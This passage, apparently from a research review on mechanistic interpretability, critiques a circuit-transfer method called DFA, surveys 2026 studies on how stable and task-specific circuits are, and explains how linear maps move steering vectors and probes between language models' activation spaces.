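| DFA, held-out task | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

DFA beats every control on every task, usually by a wide margin. The margin is smallest on the indirect-object task, which is the only one without a closely related training task.

The untrained matrix and the relative-depth map show that neither chance nor a layer's position is enough to find a good circuit. The drop in performance after permuting the columns is weak evidence that the small model's information matters, because permutation would ruin any good ranking, including one learned on the target model alone.

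Scrambling is the only control that changes just the source information. It removes about three-quarters of DFA's average gain over the floor of 0.25, but only about a third of the gain on ARC-Easy. Shao and colleagues conclude that DFA relies on which source components are important. That's true in a narrow sense, but the scrambling result doesn't show that the source scores carry useful information about the particular task.

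Suppose the same five source heads score highest on every task, and W has learned to turn high scores on those heads into one good ranking of target components. The scores then carry no information about which task it is. Scrambling them would still ruin the prediction, because the high scores would be multiplied by rows of W that training had hardly changed. In the formula, the dot products with the training vectors would shrink, giving the random initial weights more influence. The dot products could also become negative, since importance scores can be negative, and this would reverse the learned ranking.

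### Where scrambled scores do better

The claim by Shao and colleagues that DFA beats simple baselines in all cases also fails for scrambled scores. In the clearest exceptions, scrambled scores beat even DFA's best result from the three training regimes:

| Source and target | Task | Attribution method | Scrambled scores | DFA, best regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | IOI | NAP-IG-Activations | 0.56 | 0.43 |
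| Llama-3 3B to 8B | ARC-Challenge | NAP-IG-Inputs | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | MCQA | NAP | 0.57 | 0.37 |

To see how common such cases are, one can count every combination of model pair, task and attribution method in the Llama and Qwen tables, 99 in all. Scrambled scores beat DFA's held-out result in 23 of them and its best result in 13:

| Source and target | DFA, held-out average | Scrambled average | Scrambled beats held-out DFA | Scrambled beats best DFA |
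|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

(The averages cover all three attribution methods and are calculated from rounded scores. Some of the wins are by only 0.01.)

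In the Llama family, real source scores clearly help on average. The exceptions could be due to chance in how the scores were shuffled, since the tables don't give the range of results over repeated shuffles.

On the Qwen pairs, scrambling hardly changes the average, so there's no sign that the small model's information contributes anything. On MCQA, the information even seems to hurt, because scrambling improves on the held-out result for all three Qwen pairs with all three attribution methods. With NAP-IG-Activations on 0.5B to 3B, it raises the CPR from 0.34 to 0.60. MCQA has only 50 test questions, and the nine comparisons share them, so this is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. The results still show that W can produce a much better circuit for this task than the one it predicts from the real scores.

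### Training on one task at a time

Shao and colleagues also train W on one task at a time and test it on all six, which gives a six-by-six matrix of CPRs for each setting. Many of the CPRs are high even when the training and test tasks differ, and training on the test task isn't always best. The matrices aren't symmetric, so training on task A can work well for task B even when training on B works badly for A. They take this as evidence that W learns partly reusable correspondences between the models, and that some training tasks produce more reusable ones than others.

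The algebra suggests another explanation. A W trained on one task produces roughly the same target ranking whichever task's source scores it is given. A high score on another task therefore shows that the same target components work for both tasks, but not that the second task's source scores helped to choose them. The asymmetry is also consistent with this explanation, since the circuit found for one task may include everything a second task needs, while the second task's circuit lacks some of what the first needs.

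The related-task regime is part of the same experiment, because W trains on a single partner task. The results below are for Llama-3 1B to 3B with NAP-IG-Inputs, for the matrix and for the variant of DFA with a two-layer network:

| Test task | Matrix: same / related / held-out | Network: same / related / held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.29 / 0.43 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Subtraction | 0.45 / 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.55 / 0.40 |
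| ARC-Easy | 0.41 / 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.57 / 0.51 / 0.27 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 / 0.27 |

Training on more tasks should provide more patterns that the source scores can be used to select between, but the matrix's average result barely improves, from 0.45 with the partner task alone to 0.46 with all five other tasks.

The network averages 0.54 whether it trains on the test task or on its partner. A circuit learned for addition works about as well for subtraction as one learned for subtraction. The network's constant offsets allow it to learn a fixed mask for the target model without using the source scores, and training on only one task does little to prevent this. I think this result is the strongest hint in the experiments that DFA can score well without information from the small model, at least when a closely related task is available for training.

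### Flexibility and generalisation

The algebra helps explain why the more flexible network generalises worse than the matrix, averaging 0.32 on held-out tasks against the matrix's 0.44. If each training task has one source vector, training determines the map's output at only five points in a 528-dimensional space. Because a matrix is linear, a new source vector halfway between two training vectors gets a prediction halfway between theirs. A nonlinear network can fit the same five points and give almost any prediction between them.

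The mix of training data may also contribute. The network scores 0.51 on ARC-Easy after training on ARC-Challenge alone, but only 0.27 when the other four tasks are added. The larger training set still includes every ARC-Challenge example, but they make up less than 2% of it, and most of the rest is arithmetic and indirect-object sentences. The matrix, trained on the same mix, scores 0.47, perhaps because it can't separate the tasks as sharply and what it learns from arithmetic carries over to ARC. An experiment with equal numbers of examples per task could help distinguish the two explanations.

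Nonlinear alignment maps involve a similar trade-off, because a more flexible map fits better but its fit is weaker evidence about the models it connects. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect fit on the indirect-object task becomes simpler as a language model trains. The complexity of the simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than how well a flexible map fits.

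The regression variant, which trains the matrix to reproduce the target model's direct attribution scores, never gets above 0.26 on the indirect-object task, addition and subtraction, which isn't surprising because direct attribution itself does poorly on these tasks. The result on MCQA is harder to explain. Direct attribution scores 0.47 there, and a matrix can reproduce any list of scores for a single source vector, so the same-task regression should get close to 0.47. It scores 0.25, while the held-out version scores 0.43. Perhaps 110 training examples gave too few updates, or the sparsity penalty, also part of this variant, pulled the scores away from their targets. Either way, the regression seems not to have learned to reproduce the attribution scores, so its low average is weak evidence that learning from them works less well than learning from interventions.

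### The missing control

None of the four controls removes the source model altogether. To do so, one could train a single mask on the target model with the same loss, five tasks and number of updates as DFA, then test it on the sixth task. For the 3B Llama model, the mask would have 700 trainable numbers, one for each component, instead of the 369,600 weights in W. This wouldn't require a new technique, since Yu and colleagues already learn differentiable masks on a single model.

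If the fixed mask also averaged about 0.44 on held-out tasks, DFA would not need the small model to get the scores it does on its best pair, and would be a roundabout way of finding target components that are useful for many tasks. If the mask stayed near 0.25, the source scores would have to account for most of DFA's gain over the floor, because the rest of the training would be the same. A result of 0.35 would mean that they account for about half of it. It also seems quite possible that the mask would beat DFA on the Qwen pairs, where scrambling the source scores makes so little difference.

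The small model's information may matter more for some tasks than others. I expect a fixed mask to do well on arithmetic and ARC, because each test task there has a counterpart in the training set. The indirect-object task has none, so it's the best test of whether the small model contributes. But DFA scores only 0.31 on it from Llama-3 1B to 3B, so there is little gain to explain.

A second check, which would need no extra training, is to give a trained W the source scores from the wrong task, such as the indirect-object scores when the test task is addition. Unlike scrambled scores, these would have high and low values in realistic places but contain the wrong task information. If CPR barely changed, W would be predicting much the same circuit for both tasks. If CPR fell sharply, that would be evidence that DFA uses the task information in the small model's scores, and much better evidence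 than the scrambling test provides.

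## Are circuits stable and specific enough to be transferred?

DFA can get useful information about a task from the source model's importance scores only if the scores stay much the same when researchers repeat the attribution on other examples of the task, and change when the task changes. Five studies from 2026 tested one or both of these conditions. Most of them work with edges rather than whole components, so not all of their results apply directly to DFA.

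### One copying rule, 75 circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should output the target. The words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data, or from a control mix. The rule is the same in all five conditions, so the task itself doesn't require different circuits.

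For each model and condition, they extracted a circuit three times, using fresh samples each time. Their main method was ACDC, which goes through the edges one at a time and drops those whose removal hardly changes the model's output.

The circuits had quite different edges. In the 1.4B model, two circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% on average (the edges they share, as a percentage of all the edges in either). Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction, not from changing the band. Only 21–27% of the edges recurred in all three runs on a band. The circuits still worked about equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another run's data, its accuracy was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own data.

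They then checked whether the edges found in only one band helped that band more than the others. They started from the edges shared by all five conditions, added one band's own edges, and measured how much accuracy rose. In the 1.4B model, it rose by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio was 81%, in the 70M model. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

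How much of the circuit is shared depends on how strictly one defines sharing. Edges present in all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 1.4B model and 71% in the 70M model. Including edges present in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70M.

These tests might have missed a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on one rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms.

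### Circuits trained to avoid each other

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with as little in common as possible. They trained a mask over GPT-2's edges to find a circuit for the indirect-object task, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, even with all other edges set to zero. They share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had an average accuracy above 99%, but only 11 edges were common to all of them.

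Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs don't converge on a common core, but those 11 edges reach over 90% accuracy on their own, which complicates that conclusion. Just three of them still reach 86.7%. These three lead from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. When Chen and colleagues forbade all three during training, they couldn't find a circuit for the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. They found good circuits only after splitting the task by the order in which the two names first appear.

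Three edges may be enough because the circuit can get most answers right by counting names. Researchers had already identified this head in GPT-2 Small as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that the head normally uses to choose where to attend, so it should attend to every position equally. It would then lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once, leaving the other name ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit works without the steps that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia.

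The training loss also affects how much the circuits vary. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask, the least similar pair of circuits for the indirect-object task overlapped by 34% when the loss compared full output distributions, but by 6% when it only rewarded the right name. DFA's loss also compares full distributions, so its circuits may vary less than the 4.1% figure suggests.

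Comparing circuits by edge overlap can also make them look more different than they would at DFA's level of detail. GPT-2 Small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit with over 1,100 edges can easily involve most of them. Two circuits could share nearly all their components but few edges.

### New samples and new wordings

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation between repeated circuit extractions to how integrated gradients score an edge. They studied GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement and year completion.

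Averaging the slope gives every step equal weight, even if the activation moves much further in some steps than in others. Suppose an activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, and the slopes are 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, but integrated gradients give 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11. Wu and colleagues multiply each slope by the change in its own step, which gives 0.67. They compared circuits found on four samples of 1,000 prompts. The circuits from their method overlapped with each other at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. NAP-IG-Inputs, the procedure behind DFA's main results, has the same weakness as integrated gradients.

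Better scoring doesn't remove the variation caused by rephrasing. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. When they ran only the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on a prompt with a different template, it favoured the wrong verb form, although the full model had favoured the right one.

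They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. The first claim is plausible, but low overlap alone is weak evidence for it, because the differing circuits in the copying task transferred well. Testing each circuit on the other wording is more informative.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the variants differing in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs, transfer worked in only one direction, and in 7 it failed in both.

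One-way transfer may just mean that the circuit for the harder variant includes what the easier variant needs. Rai and colleagues also count any drop larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others are large. One task gives a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about one of the boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

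### Does a dataset have one circuit?

Attribution methods usually average scores over a dataset and return a single circuit, whether or not the model processes all the examples in the same way. To see what happens when it doesn't, Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, addition and the box task, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the faithfulness values for circuits with 5% of the model's edges:

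| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed dataset gives a circuit that performs at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It is mostly the two separate circuits combined. Of its edges, 28% occur in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Its high faithfulness alone would give no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

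The same thing could happen in DFA's source model. If a task's prompts use several templates that the model handles differently, the averaged importance scores describe a mixture that the matrix cannot separate. It may also happen in the target model, where training on several tasks could produce one broad circuit that serves all of them.

### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide the most direct evidence for DFA because they study whole components and use five tasks close to those of Shao and colleagues, plus Boolean logic. Their main experiments cover five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they select the highest-scoring 10% of components, and they define the task circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

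They then measured stability as the share of a single prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers. For specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing another task's circuit. They did the same for individual MLP neurons, using two attribution methods, integrated gradients (IG) and RelP:

| Unit and attribution method | Median share covered by the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit |
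|---|---|---|
| Components, IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are stable across prompts but hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits are task-specific but unstable across prompts. DFA transfers scores for whole components, so it gains stability but may lose much of the information that distinguishes one task from another.

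MLP blocks are a large part of the reason. In Llama-3.2-3B, which appears to be the 3B model that Shao and colleagues use, the IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks, which is half of the MLP blocks in the model. One of the three shared heads attends mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to task-relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani examined the shared components in this model only, so the proportion may differ in other models.

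The removal test probably exaggerates how general the components are in DFA's setting. Setting an MLP block to zero removes everything it does, including processing that any sentence needs. Li and Subramani got similar results when they used average activations instead, but that also removes much of the block's normal activity. DFA's test uses corrupted activations, which keep whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common. The overlap between circuits doesn't have this problem, since the attribution scores come from the difference between the two prompts. With IG, the component circuits of two different tasks still overlapped by 56% on average.

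Addition is an exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits made only of components that appeared for every prompt, and removed the components that addition didn't share with the other task. This eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. A good predicted circuit for addition might therefore need more than general-purpose components. DFA's high score on addition doesn't settle this, because subtraction was in the training set and may use many of the same specific components.

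Tasks could share a large core of components even though Rai and colleagues found the addition circuit useless on the box task, because components can be necessary for every task without being enough for any of them. Their circuits were also smaller, keeping 5% of the edges, while CPR depends mostly on circuits that keep between a fifth and a half of the components. These larger circuits have much more room for the general components and for parts specific to several tasks.

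DFA could therefore do well on a held-out task just by ranking generally important components first, so the lack of a fixed-mask control matters a lot.

### What overlap and faithfulness can show

Comparing DFA's predicted components with those from direct attribution on the target model is an unreliable test of whether the transfer worked. The overlap depends heavily on which attribution method is used to find the reference circuit, so a low overlap wouldn't show that the transfer had failed. When Li and Subramani ran both attribution methods on the same model and task, the component circuits overlapped by only 23% on average, less than the 56% overlap between circuits for two different tasks when IG was used for both. A high overlap could also be misleading, because it might consist mostly of MLP blocks that appear in every circuit.

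Faithfulness can be measured without a reference circuit, but it measures only how well a circuit's output matches the full model's. Wu and colleagues point out that matching the output is necessary for using the same algorithm but doesn't guarantee it. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 is probably a case where only the output matches. DFA's CPR of 0.82 on addition in the 3B Llama model doesn't show that the 1B model adds in the same way, or that the circuit's components are the only ones in the 3B model that could perform addition.

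Faithfulness can also be misleading for individual prompts. For one subject-verb prompt, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness was 0.27 away from perfect with a circuit of 31 edges, but around 80 away with a larger one. Such extreme values mostly occur when the denominator is close to zero, as with GPT-2's scores on addition. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives these prompts less influence.

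### Tests that would separate the cases

Cross-task ablation would show whether DFA's predicted circuits are specific. One would remove the circuits predicted for addition and for the indirect-object task, one at a time, and measure the damage to both tasks each time. If both removals hurt both tasks equally, DFA is mainly finding general components. Removing the shared components separately from the rest, as Li and Subramani did, would show where any specific effect comes from. Preferably, one would replace the removed activations with those from corrupted prompts, so that the test doesn't disable basic language processing. Circuits from direct attribution should get the same test, since they may be no more specific.

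To see how much of a result is due to chance, researchers could score the source model on several batches and wordings, train the matrix from several random seeds, and compare the predicted circuits. If the components change but CPR doesn't, the target model probably has several circuits that work equally well, and a mismatch with direct attribution means little. If CPR changes too, the single values that Shao and colleagues report are less reliable than they look. Keeping only the components that recur in most runs may also help. In the copying task, doing so raised circuit accuracy by about 5 points.

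The third test concerns connections. DFA's evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, so it doesn't show which route the information takes. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much these extra connections can matter. In Pythia 1.4B, keeping only the edges shared by all five conditions gives an accuracy of 0.12. Keeping all the other outgoing edges of the same components as well raises it to about 0.97. To test whether DFA has transferred a mechanism, one could search for edges among the components it selects and check whether they connect the same kinds of heads in the same order as in the source model. The search method matters, because in the four larger Pythia models, attribution with integrated gradients recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy with circuits the same size as ACDC's, while ACDC recovered 79–99%.

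All three tests would be easier to interpret on models whose mechanisms are known. One could get such models by training a smaller and a larger transformer on the two-rule task and confirming by ablation that each uses separate components for the two rules. DFA should then predict clearly different circuits for copying and for the memorised table. If it predicted nearly the same circuit for both, its scores on natural tasks would be weak evidence that it transfers anything specific.

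## How is one model's activation space mapped onto another's?

DFA keeps one number for each component, not the vectors that the components write. These numbers are enough to predict which parts of a larger model matter for a task, but to transfer a probe or a steering vector, researchers have to map the activations themselves.

### Fitting the map

They run the same text through both models and record the residual stream at one chosen layer of each. Every text gives a pair of vectors, and the aim is to find a matrix M and an offset b that predict one from the other:

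h_target ≈ M h_source + b

From the 1B Llama model, whose residual stream has 2,048 numbers, to the 8B, which has 4,096, M has about 8.4 million weights.

The usual way to fit M is ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, choose the M and b that minimise

sum over texts of ‖h_target − M h_source − b‖² + α × (sum of the squared weights in M)

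Without the second term, this is ordinary least squares. The constant α penalises large weights, which keeps M from fitting noise. If the source directions are uncorrelated, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight for each one by S / (S + α), where S is the sum of the squared source activations along that direction. With α = 10, a direction with S = 1,000 keeps 99% of its weight, while a direction with S = 1 keeps 9%. The map can therefore transfer very little of a concept that hardly varies in the text used for fitting.

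Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences and chose α on 3,200 others. The texts had no concept labels, so the maps couldn't simply learn the finding they were meant to transfer. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the activations on new sentences of the same kind, but only 13–47% on texts about the concepts of interest. A linear map between two language models is therefore quite a rough approximation, and it tends to be least accurate on the kind of text where researchers want to use it.

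### The transferability hypothesis

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a single affine map can approximately convert one model's activations into another's if the two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data. The map would connect some layer of the first model to some layer of the second and would work for any text similar to the training data.

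The argument starts from the idea that both models learn the same set of features, because the same text contains the same patterns. Imagine a shared space that is wider than either model's residual stream, in which each feature is a direction. For a given text, let u be the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Each model then stores a compressed version of u:

h_source = P_source u + b_source

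h_target = P_target u + b_target

The matrices P_source and P_target project the shared space down to each model's width. To get from one model to the other, one undoes the first projection and applies the second:

M = P_target × (pseudo-inverse of P_source)

b = b_target − M b_source

The pseudo-inverse is the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that doesn't have one.

This argument holds only if the same features are active at the same strength in both models at the chosen layers. Bello and colleagues say they therefore pair layers at a similar relative depth. However, their training details list layer 20 for both Gemma-2 2B (77% of the way up its 26 layers) and Gemma-2 9B (48% of the way up its 42).

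The shared tokenizer also makes it easier to collect paired activations. Because both models split text into the same tokens, every token gives a pair, and Bello and colleagues could use ten million pairs. Sadeghi and Becker worked with models whose tokenizers differ, so the tokens don't line up. They therefore used only the last token of each text, by which point both models have read all of it.

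The derivation also has a gap. Bello and colleagues assume that the shared space is wider than the source model's residual stream, so projecting u into the source model loses information that the pseudo-inverse can't restore. Suppose the shared space has three features, and the source model stores them in two dimensions as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A text with only the first two features active is (1, 1, 0) in the shared space, and a text with only the third is (0, 0, 1), but both give the source state (1, 1). The pseudo-inverse returns (0.33, 0.33, 0.67) for both. If the target model has room to store all three features separately, its states for the two texts can differ, but any map from the source state gives the same output for both.

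The equations are therefore exact only if the features have no component in the directions that the source model discards, or if the target model discards those directions too. A fitted map can do better than the pseudo-inverse by using statistics, for instance if the third feature is much more common than the other two together. But the map depends more on statistical inference when the small model distinguishes less between features.

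### A test with sparse autoencoders

Bello and colleagues support the idea of a shared space by comparing SAEs trained on the two Gemma models. Each SAE has a matrix of 16,384 feature directions. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's matrix to the 2B model's, matching them row by row. The total error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) was about 114, far lower than for random matrices of the same shape. They call this strong evidence that the two feature spaces are close to linearly related.

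I don't think it is. SAEs usually keep every feature direction at length 1. If these did, the 2B model's matrix has a total size of 128 (the square root of 16,384), and an error of 114 leaves 79% of its squared size unexplained. The regression has 3,584 predictors for 16,384 rows, so even predictors unrelated to the 2B model would leave only about 78% unexplained. The random matrices probably gave larger errors just because their entries were larger. A matrix of this shape with standard normal entries has a total size of about 6,100.

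The result isn't evidence against the hypothesis either, because two separately trained SAEs don't list their features in a matching order. Bello and colleagues' framework allows for such reordering, but this test assumes that there is none. The test would be more informative if it matched the features first, for example by how their activations correlate, as Wang and colleagues did for Pythia and Mamba.

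They also trained two maps, one from the 2B model's residual stream and one from the feature strengths that an SAE computes from that stream. The second had a lower error on held-out text (5.44 against 5.94). They expected this because going through the residual stream loses information about the features. But the SAE's only input is the residual stream, so its output can't contain any extra information. The improvement must come from the SAE's nonlinearity, perhaps combined with the larger number of weights. This suggests that a purely linear map misses part of what the small model's activations could predict.

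### How steering vectors and probes move

A steering vector is a displacement, because researchers add it to a state to get a new one. Suppose the source state moves from h to h + v. The mapped state then moves from M h + b to M (h + v) + b. The difference between them is M v, so the offset cancels:

steering vector in the target = M v

A probe is different. It turns a state into a score, the dot product w · h_source. To use it on the larger model, one needs an estimate of the source state from the target state, which requires a map in the opposite direction:

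h_source ≈ N h_target + c

Substituting this into the score gives w · (N h_target) + w · c. The first part equals (Nᵀ w) · h_target, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. The second part is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher:

probe in the target = Nᵀ w

Sadeghi and Becker credit both rules to earlier work by Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and others, who train the two maps together so that each undoes the other. Sadeghi and Becker fit each map separately, so N is generally not the inverse of M. For example, in one dimension, if two quantities each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.7, the regression slope is 0.7 in either direction, and mapping a value across and back shrinks it to 0.49 of its original size.

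A small example shows both rules. Suppose the source model has two dimensions, the target has three, and the fitted map is

t₁ = s₁ + 1

t₂ = 2 s₂

t₃ = s₁ + 3

The source state (2, 1) maps to (3, 2, 5). If we steer the source by v = (1, 1), its new state is (3, 2), which maps to (4, 4, 6). The target state moves by (1, 2, 1), which is M v.

The probe w = (1, 1) scores the source state (2, 1) as 3. One reverse map that undoes the forward map is s₁ = (t₁ + t₃)/2 − 2 and s₂ = t₂/2. Its matrix turns the probe into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores the target state (3, 2, 5) as 5. Adding the reverse map's constant of −2 gives 3, the same as the source score.

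If we had moved the probe by the steering rule instead, it would have become (1, 2, 1), which computes 2s₁ + 4s₂ + 4. The original probe weighted the two source dimensions equally, but this one gives the second twice the weight of the first. This reverses some comparisons. For example, the original probe scores (3, 0) and (0, 2) as 3 and 2, while this one scores them as 10 and 12.

The two rules give the same answer if the map only rotates or reflects the space, because the transpose of such a map's matrix is also its inverse. Sadeghi and Becker use this kind of map, called an orthogonal Procrustes map, as a control.

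### Adding the offset to a steering vector

Bello and colleagues write the mapped steering vector as M v + b, with the offset included. This treats v as a state and not as a displacement. In the example, where b = (1, 0, 3), it changes the result considerably:

| Steering vector in the source | M v | M v + b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −2, 1) | (2, −2, 4) |

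The two source vectors are 90° apart. They are 109° apart when mapped without the offset and 48° apart when mapped with it. The offset b adds the same component to every vector, so vectors for unrelated concepts become more alike. If b is much longer than M v, the mapped vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and the target model moves towards its own average state whatever concept the researcher intended.

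The size of the problem also depends on the length of v, since doubling v doubles M v but leaves b unchanged. Bello and colleagues rescale the mapped vector to a standard length before using it, which doesn't remove the component added by b. They don't report how long b is compared with M v, so it's hard to say how much the offset affected their experiments. Steering with b alone would be a simple check.

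Rescaling is still a good idea because activations can differ greatly in size between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker use, the residual stream has a norm of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore use only the direction of M v and scale it relative to the norm of the target model's residual stream.

### The limit set by the smaller model's width

In the example, t₃ equals t₁ + 2 for every source state. The mapped states therefore all lie in a plane, so no steering vector from the source model can raise t₁ while lowering t₃.

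The same limit applies to real models. A linear map from 2,048 dimensions can reach at most a 2,048-dimensional subspace, half of the 8B Llama model's 4,096 dimensions. If the larger model represents a concept along a direction outside that subspace, no steering vector mapped from the 1B model can point in that direction. A mapped probe has the same restriction, because Nᵀ w is a combination of the 2,048 rows of N.

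Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so half of the dimensions may carry more than half of the information. If most of the variation in the 8B model's activations lies in fewer than 2,048 directions, the map could in principle capture most of it. But concepts that the small model never learned may well lie in the directions the map misses.

A nonlinear map has the same limit. It can bend the subspace into a curved surface, but the surface still has at most 2,048 dimensions because each point on it depends on only 2,048 numbers.

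The limit also doesn't explain all of the error in practice. Sadeghi and Becker compare models of similar size, and their maps still leave 30–52% of the variance unexplained on neutral text.

### Which layers to pair

Mapping a whole model also requires choosing which source layer should predict each target layer. The 1B Llama model has 16 layers and the 3B has 28, so their layers can't be paired one to one.

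Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, compare four existing ways of choosing:

- Equal relative depth. Command-V, a method for moving fine-tuned behaviour between models, multiplies the target layer's number by the ratio of the two depths and rounds down. From 16 layers to 28, target layers 14 and 15 both get source layer 8. It then fits a separate linear regression for each pair.
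- Counting back from the output. The last layer pairs with the last, the one before it with the one before it, and so on. In this version, the source model needs at least as many layers as the target, which rules out most transfers from a small model to a large one.
- Similarity of activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the activations of many prompts relate to one another in each layer. If the same prompts are close together in two layers, the layers get a high score, even if their widths differ. Each target layer then uses a blend of all the source layers, with more weight on those with higher scores.
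- Optimal transport. Hierarchical optimal transport (HOT) looks for the cheapest way to match the individual features of one layer to those of another. It does this for every pair of layers and then uses the resulting costs to match the layers themselves.

The choice of which layers to pair matters because the two models may reach the same stage of processing at different depths. Layers at equal depth can also do different things, as with the number-comparison heads that Bhardia and colleagues found in Qwen and Gemma. But what an early layer writes to the residual stream usually stays there, so an imperfect pairing can still give a usable map.

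In an appendix, Bello and colleagues suggest predicting each target layer from all the source layers at once, with a separate matrix for every pair of layers. They didn't train this mapping because of the resources it would require. Mapping the 1B Llama model to the 3B model would take 448 matrices with about 2.8 billion weights in total, nearly as many as the 3B model itself has.

### MATCHA

Sudakov and colleagues' own method, MATCHA, also lets every target layer use all the source layers, but it needs far fewer weights. It splits the mapping into a layer map, which blends the source layers, and a feature map, which converts the blend to the target model's coordinates.

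The layer map uses the same mechanism as an attention head, with layers in place of tokens:

1. Each target layer has a query, a vector that MATCHA learns in training and keeps the same for every prompt. It can't depend on the target model's activations, since those are what MATCHA has to predict.
2. Each source layer gets a key, which MATCHA computes by multiplying the layer's activation by a learned matrix. The keys therefore change with the prompt.
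3. For each target layer, MATCHA takes the dot product of its query with every key, scales the results, and turns them into weights with a softmax.
4. It averages the source layers' activations using these weights.

Suppose a target layer has scaled scores of 1, 2 and 1 for three source layers. The softmax gives weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so the blend is mostly the middle layer. Repeating this for every target layer gives a matrix with a row for each target layer and a column for each source layer. Researchers can read from this matrix which source layers correspond to each target layer.

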